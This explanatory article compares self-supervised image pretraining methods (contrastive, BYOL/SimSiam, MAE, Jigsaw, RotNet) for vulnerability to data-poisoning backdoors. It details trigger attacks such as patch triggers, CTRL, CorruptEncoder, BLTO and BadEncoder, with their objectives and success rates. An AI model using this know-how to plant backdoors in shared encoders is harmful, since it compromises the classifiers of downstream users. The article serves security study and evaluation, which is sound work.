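# How different kinds of self-supervised image pretraining compare in their vulnerability to data poisoning

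## What are these pretraining methods, and how is poisoning them measured?

Self-supervised pretraining trains an image encoder on unlabeled pictures, using a task built from the pictures themselves. The encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a feature vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that describes the image. After pretraining, other people reuse the encoder by passing their own labeled images through it and training a classifier on the resulting feature vectors, usually with far fewer labels than a network trained from scratch would need. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which a company with large computing resources pretrains the encoder and its customers build classifiers for their own "downstream" tasks.

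Because the task needs no labels, the pictures can come straight from the web in quantities too large to check. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) describes an encoder pretrained on about 940 million public Instagram images. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) points out that inspecting such a collection would take about as much work as labeling it. An attacker can therefore put altered images online and wait for a collection script to pick them up. This is data poisoning, and its usual aim is to give the encoder a backdoor. An encoder with a backdoor gives ordinary images ordinary features, but if an image carries a mark chosen by the attacker, the encoder gives it the features of a class the attacker has picked. Whether an encoder acquires such a backdoor may depend on what its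 pretraining task rewards.

### Contrastive methods: SimCLR and MoCo

SimCLR and MoCo are joint-embedding methods: they train the encoder to give two views of one image similar features. A view is a randomly cropped and altered copy of a training image. In SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, the alterations are a random crop enlarged back to full size, a random color distortion and a random blur. Each training step takes a batch of N images and makes two views of each, 2N in all. The encoder turns every view into a feature vector, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps that vector to another one, *z*, which goes into the loss. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of two different images form a negative pair. For a positive pair (*i*, *j*) the loss is

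$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. The sum runs over the other 2N − 1 views in the batch, and the temperature τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. Minimizing the loss favors features that make a view easier to match with its twin than with a view of any other image. A batch of 8,192 images provides 16,382 negatives for every positive pair. After training, practitioners discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

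MoCo uses the same kind of loss, known as InfoNCE, but draws its negatives from a different place. One view, the query *q*, goes through the encoder. The other view, the key *k*₊, goes through a second copy of the network, the momentum encoder. With the logarithm of the fraction split into two terms, the loss of He and colleagues is

$$\ell(q) = \log\Big(e^{\,q \cdot k_+/\tau} + \sum_{n=1}^{K} e^{\,q \cdot k_n/\tau}\Big) - \frac{q \cdot k_+}{\tau}$$

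The bracket holds the one positive key and, in the sum, K negative keys, and the negatives sit in a queue. At each step the newest batch of keys enters the queue and the oldest leaves, so the number of negatives no longer depends on the size of the batch. Gradient descent changes only the query encoder. The weights of the momentum encoder follow by the rule

$$\theta_k \leftarrow m\,\theta_k + (1-m)\,\theta_q$$

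with *m* = 0.999 by default, which moves them a thousandth of the way toward the query encoder at each step. Keys that entered the queue at different moments therefore come from nearly the same network and remain comparable. What the loss rewards is the same as in SimCLR. Most poisoning studies use MoCo v2, an improved version that keeps the queue and the momentum encoder.

A contrastive loss pulls the two views of a poisoned image together and pushes each of them away from the views of other images, including any other poisoned images in the same batch or queue.

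### Methods without negative pairs: BYOL and SimSiam

If training only pulled views together, the encoder could match them perfectly by outputting the same vector for every picture, which would make the features useless. Researchers call this collapse. SimCLR and MoCo prevent it with negative pairs, while BYOL and SimSiam avoid it by treating the two views differently.

BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced, has an online network and a target network. Each receives one view of the image. The online network has an additional part, the predictor, which tries to predict the target network's output. Writing *p* for the prediction and *z′* for the target's output, both scaled to length one, the loss is

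$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert p - z' \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(p, z')$$

BYOL's loss is low when the online network can predict, from one view of an image, how the target network will represent the other view. BYOL then swaps the views, computes the loss again, and adds the two losses. A stop-gradient treats *z′*, the target network's output, as a constant, so gradient descent updates only the online network. The target network's weights are a moving average of the online network's, updated by the same kind of rule as in MoCo, with a decay rate that starts at 0.996 and rises to 1. Grill and colleagues saw no collapse in their experiments, and they hypothesize that the combination of the predictor and the slow-moving target prevents it.

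Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, showed that the moving average is dispensable. In their method, SimSiam, both views go through the same encoder. A predictor acts on one side and a stop-gradient on the other, and the roles then switch:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2} D(p_1, \mathrm{stopgrad}(z_2)) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(p_2, \mathrm{stopgrad}(z_1)), \qquad D(p,z) = -\cos(p,z)$$

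Like BYOL's loss, this one rewards predicting one view's representation from the other view. BYOL's loss for one ordering of the views equals 2 + 2*D, so the two formulas differ only by a constant and a scale. The important difference is that the target vector comes from a slowly changing average in BYOL and from the current encoder in SimSiam. The stop-gradient is essential to SimSiam. On ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes, removing it lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier on the features from 67.7% to 0.1%, which is what guessing would achieve.

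The poisoning literature often calls all four methods "contrastive". For example, *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts BYOL and SimSiam as contrastive learning, although neither contrasts different images. A claim about attacks on "contrastive learning" may therefore rest on experiments with any of the four.

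*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, a form of self-distillation in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. DINO also uses no negative pairs, but it compares the two outputs as probability distributions, with a cross-entropy loss.

### Masked-image modeling: MAE

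Masked-image modeling trains a network to predict hidden parts of an image from the visible parts, and it involves no pair of views. The best-known example is the masked autoencoder, or MAE, of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. MAE cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches. It then hides a random 75% of them, or 147. The encoder is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and it receives only the 49 that remain. A smaller network, the decoder, takes the encoder's output together with placeholders for the missing patches and predicts the missing pixels. If *M* is the set of hidden patches, *x* the true pixel values of a patch, *x̂* the predicted ones and *P* the number of values per patch, the loss is the mean squared error

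$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{i \in M} \frac{1}{P} \lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

The loss is computed only on the missing patches, which trains the encoder to produce features the decoder can use to reconstruct them. After pretraining, the decoder is discarded and the encoder receives whole images. In a variant that gives somewhat better features, the decoder predicts pixel values normalized by the mean and standard deviation of each patch.

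Some other methods hide patches as MAE does but predict something other than pixels. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes end-to-end methods such as MAE from methods with a tokenizer, a separately trained network that turns each patch into a code for the encoder and decoder to predict. MAE's loss has no term that rewards similar features for two images, or for two copies of one image, so an MAE encoder can learn to connect a trigger with a class only if the connection helps to reconstruct pixels.

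### The patch-trigger attack

Many later experiments follow the design of Saha and colleagues. The attacker chooses a target class, such as Rottweilers, and a patch trigger, which is a small fixed square. Saha and colleagues use random 4 × 4 grids of colored cells, enlarged to 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of the image area. The attacker pastes the trigger at random positions on pictures of Rottweilers and releases them. In supervised learning an attacker could also falsify labels. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels, so the attacker can link the trigger to the class only by choosing which pictures carry it.

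The victim collects the poisoned pictures along with many clean ones and pretrains an encoder in the normal way. The attacker has no influence on this step and need not know the network's architecture or the training settings. Someone then trains a classifier on the encoder's features, using clean labeled images. The classifier performs about as well on ordinary test images as one built on a clean encoder. If the attack succeeds, however, the classifier classifies a picture of a laptop or a goose as "Rottweiler" when the attacker pastes the trigger on it.

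Other attacks keep this outline but change the poisoned images. Some replace the visible patch with a faint disturbance spread over the whole image. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) place an image of the target class next to an image of something else that contains the trigger, so that random cropping often takes one view from each half.

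### Poison rate, false positives and attack success rate

The poison rate is the share of the pretraining images that the attacker has altered or added. Most of the comparisons use ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 127,000 training images, or roughly 1,300 per class. Saha and colleagues use a poison rate of 0.5%, which is about 650 images, but these all belong to the target class, so half of that class carries the trigger.

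Poison rates are therefore not directly comparable across datasets. An attacker who only alters existing images of one class cannot exceed 1% on ImageNet-100, or 0.1% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, so half of one class is 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set. Chen and colleagues poison about 2,500 CIFAR-10 images but report the ratio as 0.5%, which does not match the dataset's size. The number of poisoned images and their share of the target class are more reliable measures than the percentage alone.

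To measure the result, researchers paste the trigger on every test image and count the false positives (FP), the images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class. The attack success rate (ASR) turns the count into a percentage:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{FP}}{\text{number of test images outside the target class}}$$

The ImageNet-100 test set has 50 images per class, so the 99 classes other than the target give 4,950 possible false positives, as Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues explain in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*. For MoCo v2, Saha and colleagues counted an average of 461 false positives over ten pairs of trigger and target class, which is an attack success rate (ASR) of 461 / 4,950, or 9.3%. A classifier that guessed randomly among the 100 classes would produce about 50, or 1%. The full ImageNet has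 49,950 test images outside the target class, so 461 false positives there would be an ASR of only 0.9%. A raw count therefore means little without the size of the test set.

Studies can also differ in whether they include test images that already belong to the target class when calculating ASR. This hardly matters on ImageNet-100, but on a dataset with ten classes these images make up a tenth of the test set, and including them can raise a low ASR by almost ten percentage points.

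### The clean-encoder baseline

Some triggered images would be classified as the target class even without poisoning, because the patch covers part of the picture and may happen to look like something in that class. The clean-encoder baseline measures this effect as the ASR or FP of the same trigger on an encoder trained without poison. The patches of Saha and colleagues produced only 23 false positives on average on a clean MoCo v2 encoder, an ASR of 0.5%, so nearly all of the 461 come from the poison.

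For other triggers, the baseline can account for most of an attack's apparent success. Chen and colleagues examined BLTO, an attack that trains a network to generate its triggers, and found that these triggers contain strong features of the target class. On CIFAR-10, the triggers reached an ASR of 80 to 90% on encoders trained without poisoned images. Correcting for this effect reduced the attack's ASR against MoCo v2 from 99.1% to 13.1%. Without the correction, a ranking of pretraining methods under such an attack would mostly reflect how well each encoder recognizes the target class. To avoid this problem, Shen and colleagues define a separate baseline figure, ASR-B, to compare with the ASR.

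The experiments also report accuracy on clean images, for two reasons. An attack that lowered this accuracy would attract attention, and a badly trained encoder makes many mistakes, some of which count as false positives.

### Linear probe and fine-tuning

An encoder has no classes of its own, so every FP or ASR figure depends on the classifier built on top of it. A linear probe is a single linear classifier trained on the features of a frozen encoder. Saha and colleagues train theirs on 1% (about 13 images per class) or 10% of the labels in ImageNet-100. None of these labeled images is poisoned. Fine-tuning continues to train the whole encoder on labeled data for the later task.

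A linear probe leaves the pretrained features unchanged, including any backdoor, while fine-tuning updates the encoder's weights on clean data and may weaken the backdoor. A low ASR after fine-tuning can therefore mean either that the encoder never learned the trigger during pretraining or that fine-tuning removed it.

The choice also depends on the pretraining method. Joint-embedding methods do well under a linear probe, while MAE's features are harder to separate with a linear classifier. Kaiming He and colleagues measured 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet for a large MAE encoder with a linear probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning. Training only the last of the encoder's 24 blocks along with the classifier gave 81.0%. The two scores were largely uncorrelated across their design choices. When they varied the share of hidden patches, linear-probe accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 73.5%, while fine-tuned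 accuracy changed much less. Researchers who test MAE therefore tend to fine-tune it, as Saha and colleagues did, even when they use a linear probe for every other method.

### Poisoned data and tampered encoders

In a data-poisoning attack the attacker handles pictures and nothing else. Another group of attacks changes the encoder itself. In BadEncoder, the attack of Jia and colleagues, the attacker starts from a finished, clean encoder. The attacker may be the provider who trained it, or a third party who downloads it, alters it and publishes it again. Besides the encoder, the attack needs a few reference images of the target class and a "shadow" set of unlabeled images. It then adjusts the encoder's weights to minimize a weighted sum of two losses. An effectiveness loss pulls the features of triggered shadow images toward those of the reference images, and keeps the reference images' own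 features where the clean encoder put them. A utility loss keeps the features of clean shadow images unchanged, so that nobody notices a drop in accuracy. In simplified form, the part that creates the backdoor is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - \cos\big(f(x_s \oplus p),\, f(x_r)\big)\right]$$

where *f* is the encoder, *x*ₛ a shadow image, *p* the trigger, ⊕ the act of pasting and *x*ᵣ a reference image.

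This formula links the trigger to the target class directly, and it is the same whichever method produced the encoder. Nobody optimizes such a term in data poisoning. The link has to arise as a by-product of the pretraining task, whether that is telling images apart, predicting one view from another or reconstructing pixels, so only data poisoning tests the pretraining method. Chen and colleagues treat BadEncoder as an upper bound on what poisoned data could achieve. In their ImageNet-100 experiments, it reached an ASR between 94% and 98% on MoCo v2, BYOL, SimSiam and SimCLR. On CIFAR-10 the ASR varied more widely, from 65% to 82%, so the starting encoder does have some influence. But that influence is on how easily an attacker can overwrite existing features, which is separate from whether pretraining picks up a trigger.

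Papers use different names for this distinction. Dai and colleagues distinguish data-poisoning-only attacks from encoder-controlled ones. *DEFUSE* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoored inputs, separates data poisoning from training manipulation, in which the attacker controls the whole pretraining run and then releases the model. Shen and colleagues divide attacks by phase and add attacks that poison the labeled images of the later task. On CIFAR-10, their highest success rates against masked-image modeling were 99.62% for poisoned labeled images, 96.48% for tampering with a released encoder and 98.89% for poisoned pretraining images, the last with nine copies of the trigger on each picture. Only the 98.89% is relevant to how masked-image modeling responds to poisoned pretraining data.

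## What did the first side-by-side test of six methods find?

Saha and colleagues were also the first to compare pretraining methods under the patch-trigger attack. They trained encoders with six methods on the same poisoned dataset and compared the false positives. The attack worked on MoCo v2, BYOL and a relative of BYOL called MSF, all of which train the encoder to match views. It had a small effect on MAE and almost none on two older methods, Jigsaw and RotNet.

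### The methods and the setup

*Mean Shift for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) introduced MSF, short for mean shift. BYOL pulls the features of one view of an image toward those of another view. MSF instead keeps a large memory of image features, finds the ones nearest to the second view's features, and pulls the first view's features toward their mean. With a single neighbor, MSF is identical to BYOL. Saha and colleagues used ten neighbors and a memory of about 128,000 entries.

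Jigsaw cuts a picture into tiles, shuffles them and trains the network to recognize the ordering, in this test from a list of 2,000. RotNet turns the picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the angle. Saha and colleagues suspected that the encoder learns the trigger by matching two views of a picture. Neither Jigsaw nor RotNet does this, so the team expected both to withstand the attack.

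Each of the ten experiments paired a randomly chosen ImageNet-100 class, such as Rottweiler or gas mask, with one trigger. The attacker pasted this trigger, a 50 × 50 patch, on half of the target class's images, or 0.5% of the data. MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, for 200 epochs (passes through the data). MAE trained a ViT-B, a much larger vision transformer, for 800 epochs, while Jigsaw and RotNet trained for 105.

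The researchers then trained a linear probe on 1% of the labels for every method except MAE, where they fine-tuned the whole encoder. They kept each method close to its usual settings rather than using the same settings for all. For example, they trained the linear classifier for 500 epochs for BYOL and 40 for MoCo v2, with different optimizers.

### The average results

The table gives averages over the ten targets. Accuracy is the poisoned encoder's accuracy on ordinary images, and FP is the count of triggered images, out of a possible 4,950.

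| Method | Clean-image accuracy | FP, clean encoder | FP, poisoned encoder | ASR, poisoned encoder | Lowest and highest FP, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 50.1% | 30 | 461 | 9.3% | 96 to 1,480 |
| BYOL | 61.6% | 32 | 1,442 | 29.1% | 289 to 3,682 |
| MSF | 60.1% | 17 | 830 | 16.8% | 14 to 2,520 |
| Jigsaw | 20.2% | 61 | 58 | 1.2% | 5 to 88 |
| RotNet | 20.3% | 52 | 63 | 1.3% | 13 to 154 |
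| MAE | 64.6% | 15 | 82 | 1.7% | 13 to 291 |

The clean-encoder figures in the table are averages of the individual results for all ten targets. They differ slightly from the published averages, such as 23 for MoCo v2 and 13 for MAE, which match the averages for only the first five targets.

Poisoning multiplied the false positives by about 16 for MoCo v2, 46 for BYOL and 49 for MSF. It did not lower the models' accuracy on ordinary images, so a customer who checked only that accuracy would not notice the poisoning.

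The attack left a weak backdoor in MAE that remained even after fine-tuning on clean images. The poisoned MAE, Jigsaw and RotNet encoders had similar numbers of false positives (82, 58 and 63), but these counts had changed differently from their baselines. MAE's count rose on all ten targets, and its average rose more than fivefold. Jigsaw's average fell slightly, and RotNet's count rose on six targets and fell on four.

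Saha and colleagues repeated the evaluation, without MAE, using linear classifiers trained on 10% of the labels. False positives rose to 606 for MoCo v2 (an ASR of 12.2%), 1,872 for BYOL (37.8%) and 1,491 for MSF (30.1%). Jigsaw and RotNet stayed at 46 and 32. BYOL, MSF and MoCo v2 kept their order, and BYOL again had about three times as many false positives as MoCo v2. The additional clean labels made the downstream classifier more accurate on ordinary images but also more responsive to the trigger, as one would expect if the backdoor is in the features.

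### How far the averages can be trusted

The results varied greatly from target to target. BYOL's ASR was 5.8% when the target was the vacuum cleaner and 74.4% when it was the gas mask. MAE ranged from 13 false positives (0.3%) to 291 (5.9%) on the same two targets. Each class had only one trigger, so the class, the patch or chance in training could have caused these differences.

Each average is only a rough estimate, because there are just ten targets and the results vary so much between them. If the ten class-and-trigger pairs are treated as a random sample, the standard error is about 340 false positives for BYOL, 255 for MSF and 130 for MoCo v2. Comparing the methods target by target is more informative, because it keeps the class and trigger the same.

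BYOL had more false positives than MoCo v2 on all ten targets, which would rarely happen by chance. MSF's rank is much less certain, since it had more false positives than MoCo v2 on seven targets and more than BYOL on three. MAE had fewer than BYOL on all ten. It also resisted the attack better than MoCo v2 on average, but had more false positives on two targets, the ambulance (180 versus 103) and the gas mask (291 versus 235).

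A rerun by Tejankar and colleagues gives some idea of how stable the individual numbers are. They poisoned the same ten classes with the same triggers at the same rate, and trained MoCo v2 and BYOL with the original code. On average, they counted 703 false positives (14.2%) for MoCo v2 and 2,080 (42.0%) for BYOL. Both figures are about 50% higher than the original ones, and BYOL's is still about three times MoCo v2's.

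The counts for single targets changed much more. BYOL's count for the vacuum cleaner rose from 289 to 3,210, and its count for the laptop fell from 1,823 to 356, below MoCo v2's. Part of the change may come from the linear classifier, which Tejankar and colleagues trained with a different procedure, but a result for one class and one trigger is still a poor basis for ranking pretraining methods.

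BYOL was also more vulnerable than MoCo v2 on a different dataset, CIFAR-10. When Dai and colleagues poisoned 1% of it, the same attack reached an ASR of about 13% on MoCo v2 and 39% on BYOL. A random classifier would reach about 10% because the dataset has ten classes, so the attack barely worked on MoCo v2.

### What a false-positive count leaves out

A trigger can also push images into a wrong class other than the target, and the FP figure then misses the effect.

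With the Rottweiler as target, for example, the poisoned MSF encoder produced 14 false positives, about the same as a clean one. Yet its accuracy on triggered images was 38.8%, compared with 53.9% for the clean encoder. That is roughly 750 more mistakes among the 5,000 test images, and almost none of them were "Rottweiler". The pattern was the same with the tabby cat as target. With 10% of the labels, the Rottweiler had 382 false positives and the tabby cat had 156, so the features contained some connection to the target class that the smaller set of labels had not revealed.

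Poisoning lowered accuracy on triggered images by about 14 points for BYOL, 15 for MSF and 4.5 for MoCo v2, while MAE's stayed at 55%. So poisoning did not push many of MAE's triggered images into other classes, which its low FP count alone could not rule out.

### How much poison the attack needs

Saha and colleagues varied the poison rate only for MoCo v2, from 0.05% to 1%. At 1%, where every picture of the target class carries the trigger, the model averaged 1,683 false positives, an ASR of 34%. Doubling the poisoned pictures from about 650 to about 1,300 multiplied the false positives by 3.7. At 0.05%, or about 65 pictures, the number of false positives was almost the same as with a clean encoder.

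Because the effect grows faster than the number of poisoned pictures, a comparison at one rate may not hold at another. An earlier version of the study compared four of the methods on five targets at a rate of 1%, with classifiers trained on all the labels. MoCo v2 averaged 2,383 false positives and BYOL averaged 3,292. The published BYOL average of 2,463 covers only three of the five targets. BYOL still had more false positives than MoCo v2 on four targets, but its average was only 1.4 times as high. The gap may be narrower because of the higher rate, the additional labels or the smaller set of targets. BYOL may also have had little room to increase, since it reached 4,588 of the 4,950 possible false positives on one target. The only MAE result is at 0.5%, so whether MAE would hold up if the whole class were poisoned cannot be determined from this experiment.

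The size of the dataset matters too. On the full ImageNet, Saha and colleagues poisoned all of the roughly 1,300 Rottweiler pictures, or 0.1% of the dataset. MoCo v2's false positives rose from 52 to 1,013, but that is an ASR of only 2% across the 49,950 images outside the target class. The ASR understates the damage, because the encoder had connected the patch with similar dogs as well as Rottweilers. The five classes that gained the most false positives were all dog breeds, including the Doberman and the Staffordshire bullterrier.

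The researchers then put the trigger on a tenth of the pictures in each of ten cat classes. Five of the ten most common wrong answers on triggered images were cats, led by Egyptian cat with 1,538 errors.

The attack depends on concentrating the poisoned pictures in one class or a group of similar ones. In another test, Saha and colleagues added the trigger to a random 5% of ImageNet-100, about 6,500 pictures from all classes. Accuracy on triggered images fell by 5 points, about the same drop as when they poisoned a tenth as many pictures, all from one class. They attribute this to the patch appearing in all kinds of pictures, which keeps it from becoming strongly associated with any one kind.

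### Why the MAE result is ambiguous

Saha and colleagues offer two possible reasons for MAE's low count and leave it to future work to decide between them. One is that MAE does not train the features of two views of an image to be similar. The other is that they fine-tuned the whole MAE encoder but kept the pretrained features frozen for the other methods.

If the pretraining task explains MAE's resistance, a customer who uses a frozen MAE encoder is fairly safe. If the 100 epochs of fine-tuning explain it, the same fine-tuning might have helped BYOL or MoCo v2 as well. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't test a frozen MAE encoder or a fine-tuned BYOL or MoCo v2 encoder.

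Tejankar and colleagues also name the difference in network as a confounding factor. They tested MAE with a ViT-B, but MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF with a ResNet-18. The 82 false positives are therefore better treated as a reason to test MAE further, as later studies did, than as a measure of how well masked-image modeling resists poisoning.

### Why low counts for Jigsaw and RotNet prove little

With 1% of the labels, classifiers trained on Jigsaw and RotNet features got only about 20% of ordinary images right. For the trigger patch to make a classifier label a goose "Rottweiler", the encoder has to give the patch features that the classifier associates with Rottweilers. An encoder that hardly distinguishes Rottweilers from other classes can't easily do this, so its low FP count may reflect poor features rather than resistance to poison.

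BYOL also has low accuracy and few false positives early in training. Tejankar and colleagues evaluated a poisoned BYOL encoder every 20 epochs. After 20 epochs, with the Rottweiler as the target, it had 27% accuracy and produced 73 false positives, close to the counts for Jigsaw and RotNet. After 60 epochs, it had 53% accuracy and produced 3,145 false positives. A test that stopped at epoch 20 would have made BYOL look robust. Tejankar and colleagues left Jigsaw and RotNet out of their own experiments because the two methods had low accuracy.

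Some evidence counts against this objection. With 10% of the labels, Jigsaw reached 35% accuracy and RotNet 41%, and their false positives did not increase. In the earlier version of the study, with all the labels and the entire target class poisoned, Jigsaw reached 45% accuracy and averaged 29 false positives over five targets, while RotNet reached 48% and averaged 35. These results weaken the objection but don't remove it, because more labels improve the classifier but don't change the encoder.

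RotNet did respond to the trigger. In that same earlier version, with the vacuum cleaner as target, poisoning reduced RotNet's accuracy on triggered images from 41% to 13%, but only 18 of those images were classified as vacuum cleaners. Saha and colleagues also reported each target's count as a fraction of the count for the most common wrong class, which implies that a single other class received roughly 900 images. The RotNet encoder had become very sensitive to the patch but had not tied it to the class the attacker chose. That is a failure for an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, but the encoder is still badly compromised for a customer who needs correct answers.

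## Are methods without negative pairs more or less vulnerable than SimCLR and MoCo?

The most vulnerable method changes with the attack, the dataset and the research group. Saha and colleagues counted about three times as many false positives for BYOL, which has no negative pairs, as for MoCo v2, which has them. Later studies added SimCLR, SimSiam and several new attacks, and their results don't support the explanation that negative pairs protect an encoder against poisoning. MoCo v2 and SimCLR, which both use negative pairs, often differ from each other as much as from BYOL and SimSiam, the two methods without them.

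### Five attacks on four methods

Chen and colleagues published the most detailed comparison. They ran five attacks on all four methods, pretraining each encoder for 300 epochs, then training a linear probe on the frozen features. They used about 650 poisoned images on ImageNet-100 and about 2,500 on CIFAR-10.

One of the five attacks is the plain patch of Saha and colleagues. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CTRL, which uses a faint color pattern instead of a patch. The attacker converts the color channels of a target-class picture into frequencies, strengthens two of them and converts the result back. The pattern covers the whole picture, so cropping can't remove it. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents CorruptEncoder, which places an object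 of the target class and a trigger on a background picture, far enough apart that one random crop often contains the object and another the trigger. The other two are BLTO, which generates its triggers with a network, and Chen and colleagues' own Noisy Alignment, which puts two images side by side.

The table gives the ASR in percent. The corrected BLTO rows subtract the ASR that the same triggers reach on a clean encoder.

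| Dataset | Attack | MoCo v2 | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | Plain patch | 50.9 | 33.9 | 70.2 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | CTRL | 1.1 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | CorruptEncoder | 55.1 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 26.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | BLTO | 45.1 | 51.0 | 77.6 | 31.6 |
| ImageNet-100 | BLTO, corrected | 34.0 | 33.8 | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | Noisy Alignment | 84.8 | 64.8 | 71.4 | 97.1 |
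| CIFAR-10 | Plain patch | 67.6 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 69.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL | 11.2 | 22.0 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CTRL, pretraining without blur | 40.1 | 81.1 | 67.9 | 68.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | BLTO | 99.1 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | BLTO, corrected | 13.1 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noisy Alignment | 75.9 | 85.6 | 72.6 | 79.9 |

On ImageNet-100, the plain patch worked best against BYOL, CorruptEncoder against MoCo v2, and Noisy Alignment against SimSiam. CorruptEncoder was least effective against BYOL. The order also changed with the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the plain patch was least effective against BYOL, with an ASR of 40.1%, compared with between 67% and 70% for the other three methods. Noisy Alignment was least effective against SimCLR on ImageNet-100 and most effective against it on CIFAR-10.

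Using negative pairs does not seem to make a large difference to vulnerability. Under the plain patch on ImageNet-100, the attack success rate (ASR) differed by 17 points between MoCo v2 and SimCLR, which use negative pairs, and by 19 points between BYOL and SimSiam, which do not. MoCo v2 and SimSiam had almost the same ASR. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR and SimSiam were nearly identical in both ASR (69.2% and 69.1%) and accuracy on ordinary images (70.0% and 70.1%).

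On ImageNet-100, with the corrected BLTO figures, the five attacks average 40.1% against the two methods with negative pairs and 41.1% against the two without. On CIFAR-10, where Chen and colleagues did not test CorruptEncoder, the other four attacks in their standard form average 45.0% and 39.4%. That gap comes entirely from BYOL, since SimSiam also averages 45.0%. Averages matter little to an attacker, who would choose the best attack, but a strong protective effect of negative pairs would show up in them.

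The table gives no measure of spread for its results. BYOL's ASR varied widely from target to target in Saha and colleagues' experiments, so a gap of ten or twenty points between two methods might disappear with another target.

### BYOL's better encoders

BYOL's results are hard to interpret because its encoders were much more accurate than the other methods'. In the plain-patch experiment on ImageNet-100, BYOL classified 80.3% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 66.5% for SimSiam, 67.9% for MoCo v2 and 70.9% for SimCLR. On CIFAR-10, it was 19 percentage points more accurate than SimSiam.

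The pretraining method may not be the only reason for this lead. Chen and colleagues trained BYOL with the Adam optimizer but MoCo v2 and SimSiam with stochastic gradient descent. They also trained BYOL's linear probe for 100 epochs and the other probes for 40. These differences confound the comparison of BYOL with SimSiam, even though the two methods have nearly the same loss.

Higher accuracy alone doesn't explain BYOL's ranking. Its encoder was the most accurate on both datasets, but its ASR under the plain patch was the highest on one and the lowest on the other. Chen and colleagues also trained networks with labels on the same poisoned images. The ASR for these networks was 24.8% on ImageNet-100, below all four self-supervised methods, and 80.9% on CIFAR-10, above all four. So part of the difference between the datasets is not due to self-supervision.

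### How CorruptEncoder's ranking depends on the measurement

MoCo v2 looks most vulnerable to CorruptEncoder because it classified 55.1% of triggered images as the target class. But a ranking by lost accuracy would make SimSiam look more vulnerable than MoCo v2. SimSiam's accuracy fell 41 points, from 66.1% on ordinary images to 25.0% on triggered ones, while MoCo v2's fell 36 points. The rankings differ because SimSiam put many triggered images in wrong classes other than the target.

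The result also depends on when training stops. Chen and colleagues tracked CorruptEncoder's ASR during pretraining and found that it reached 60% to 80% on both MoCo v2 and BYOL within the first 50 to 100 epochs, then often fell. They report results from the end of training, when BYOL's ASR was 20.4%, so a shorter run might have shown a much smaller gap between BYOL and MoCo v2.

Other groups got very different results with the same attack. Zhang and colleagues reported more than 90% with a poison rate of 0.5% and only three reference images. Dai and colleagues found that CorruptEncoder did no better than chance on CIFAR-10 against any of the four methods. They think the attack needs a target class that is missing from the pretraining data, because otherwise the class's many clean images interfere with the link between the class and the trigger. This would be a limit of the attack, so the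 result would be weak evidence of how the four methods rank.

### BLTO and its high clean-encoder baseline

Most of BLTO's 99% on CIFAR-10 did not come from poisoning, and the way the attack makes its triggers explains why.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, train a generator *g* and a practice encoder *f* in alternation. First they pretrain the practice encoder for a few steps on data that includes poisoned images. Then they adjust the generator so that the practice encoder gives triggered images features close to those of the target class. Writing ψ for the generator's weights and θ for the encoder's, the goal is

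$$\max_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{sim}\big(f_\theta(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\ f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\big)\right], \quad \text{where } \theta \text{ minimizes the pretraining loss on the poisoned data}$$

Here *x* is any clean image, *x*ᵣ is an image of the target class, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are random alterations such as cropping. The generator may change each color value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

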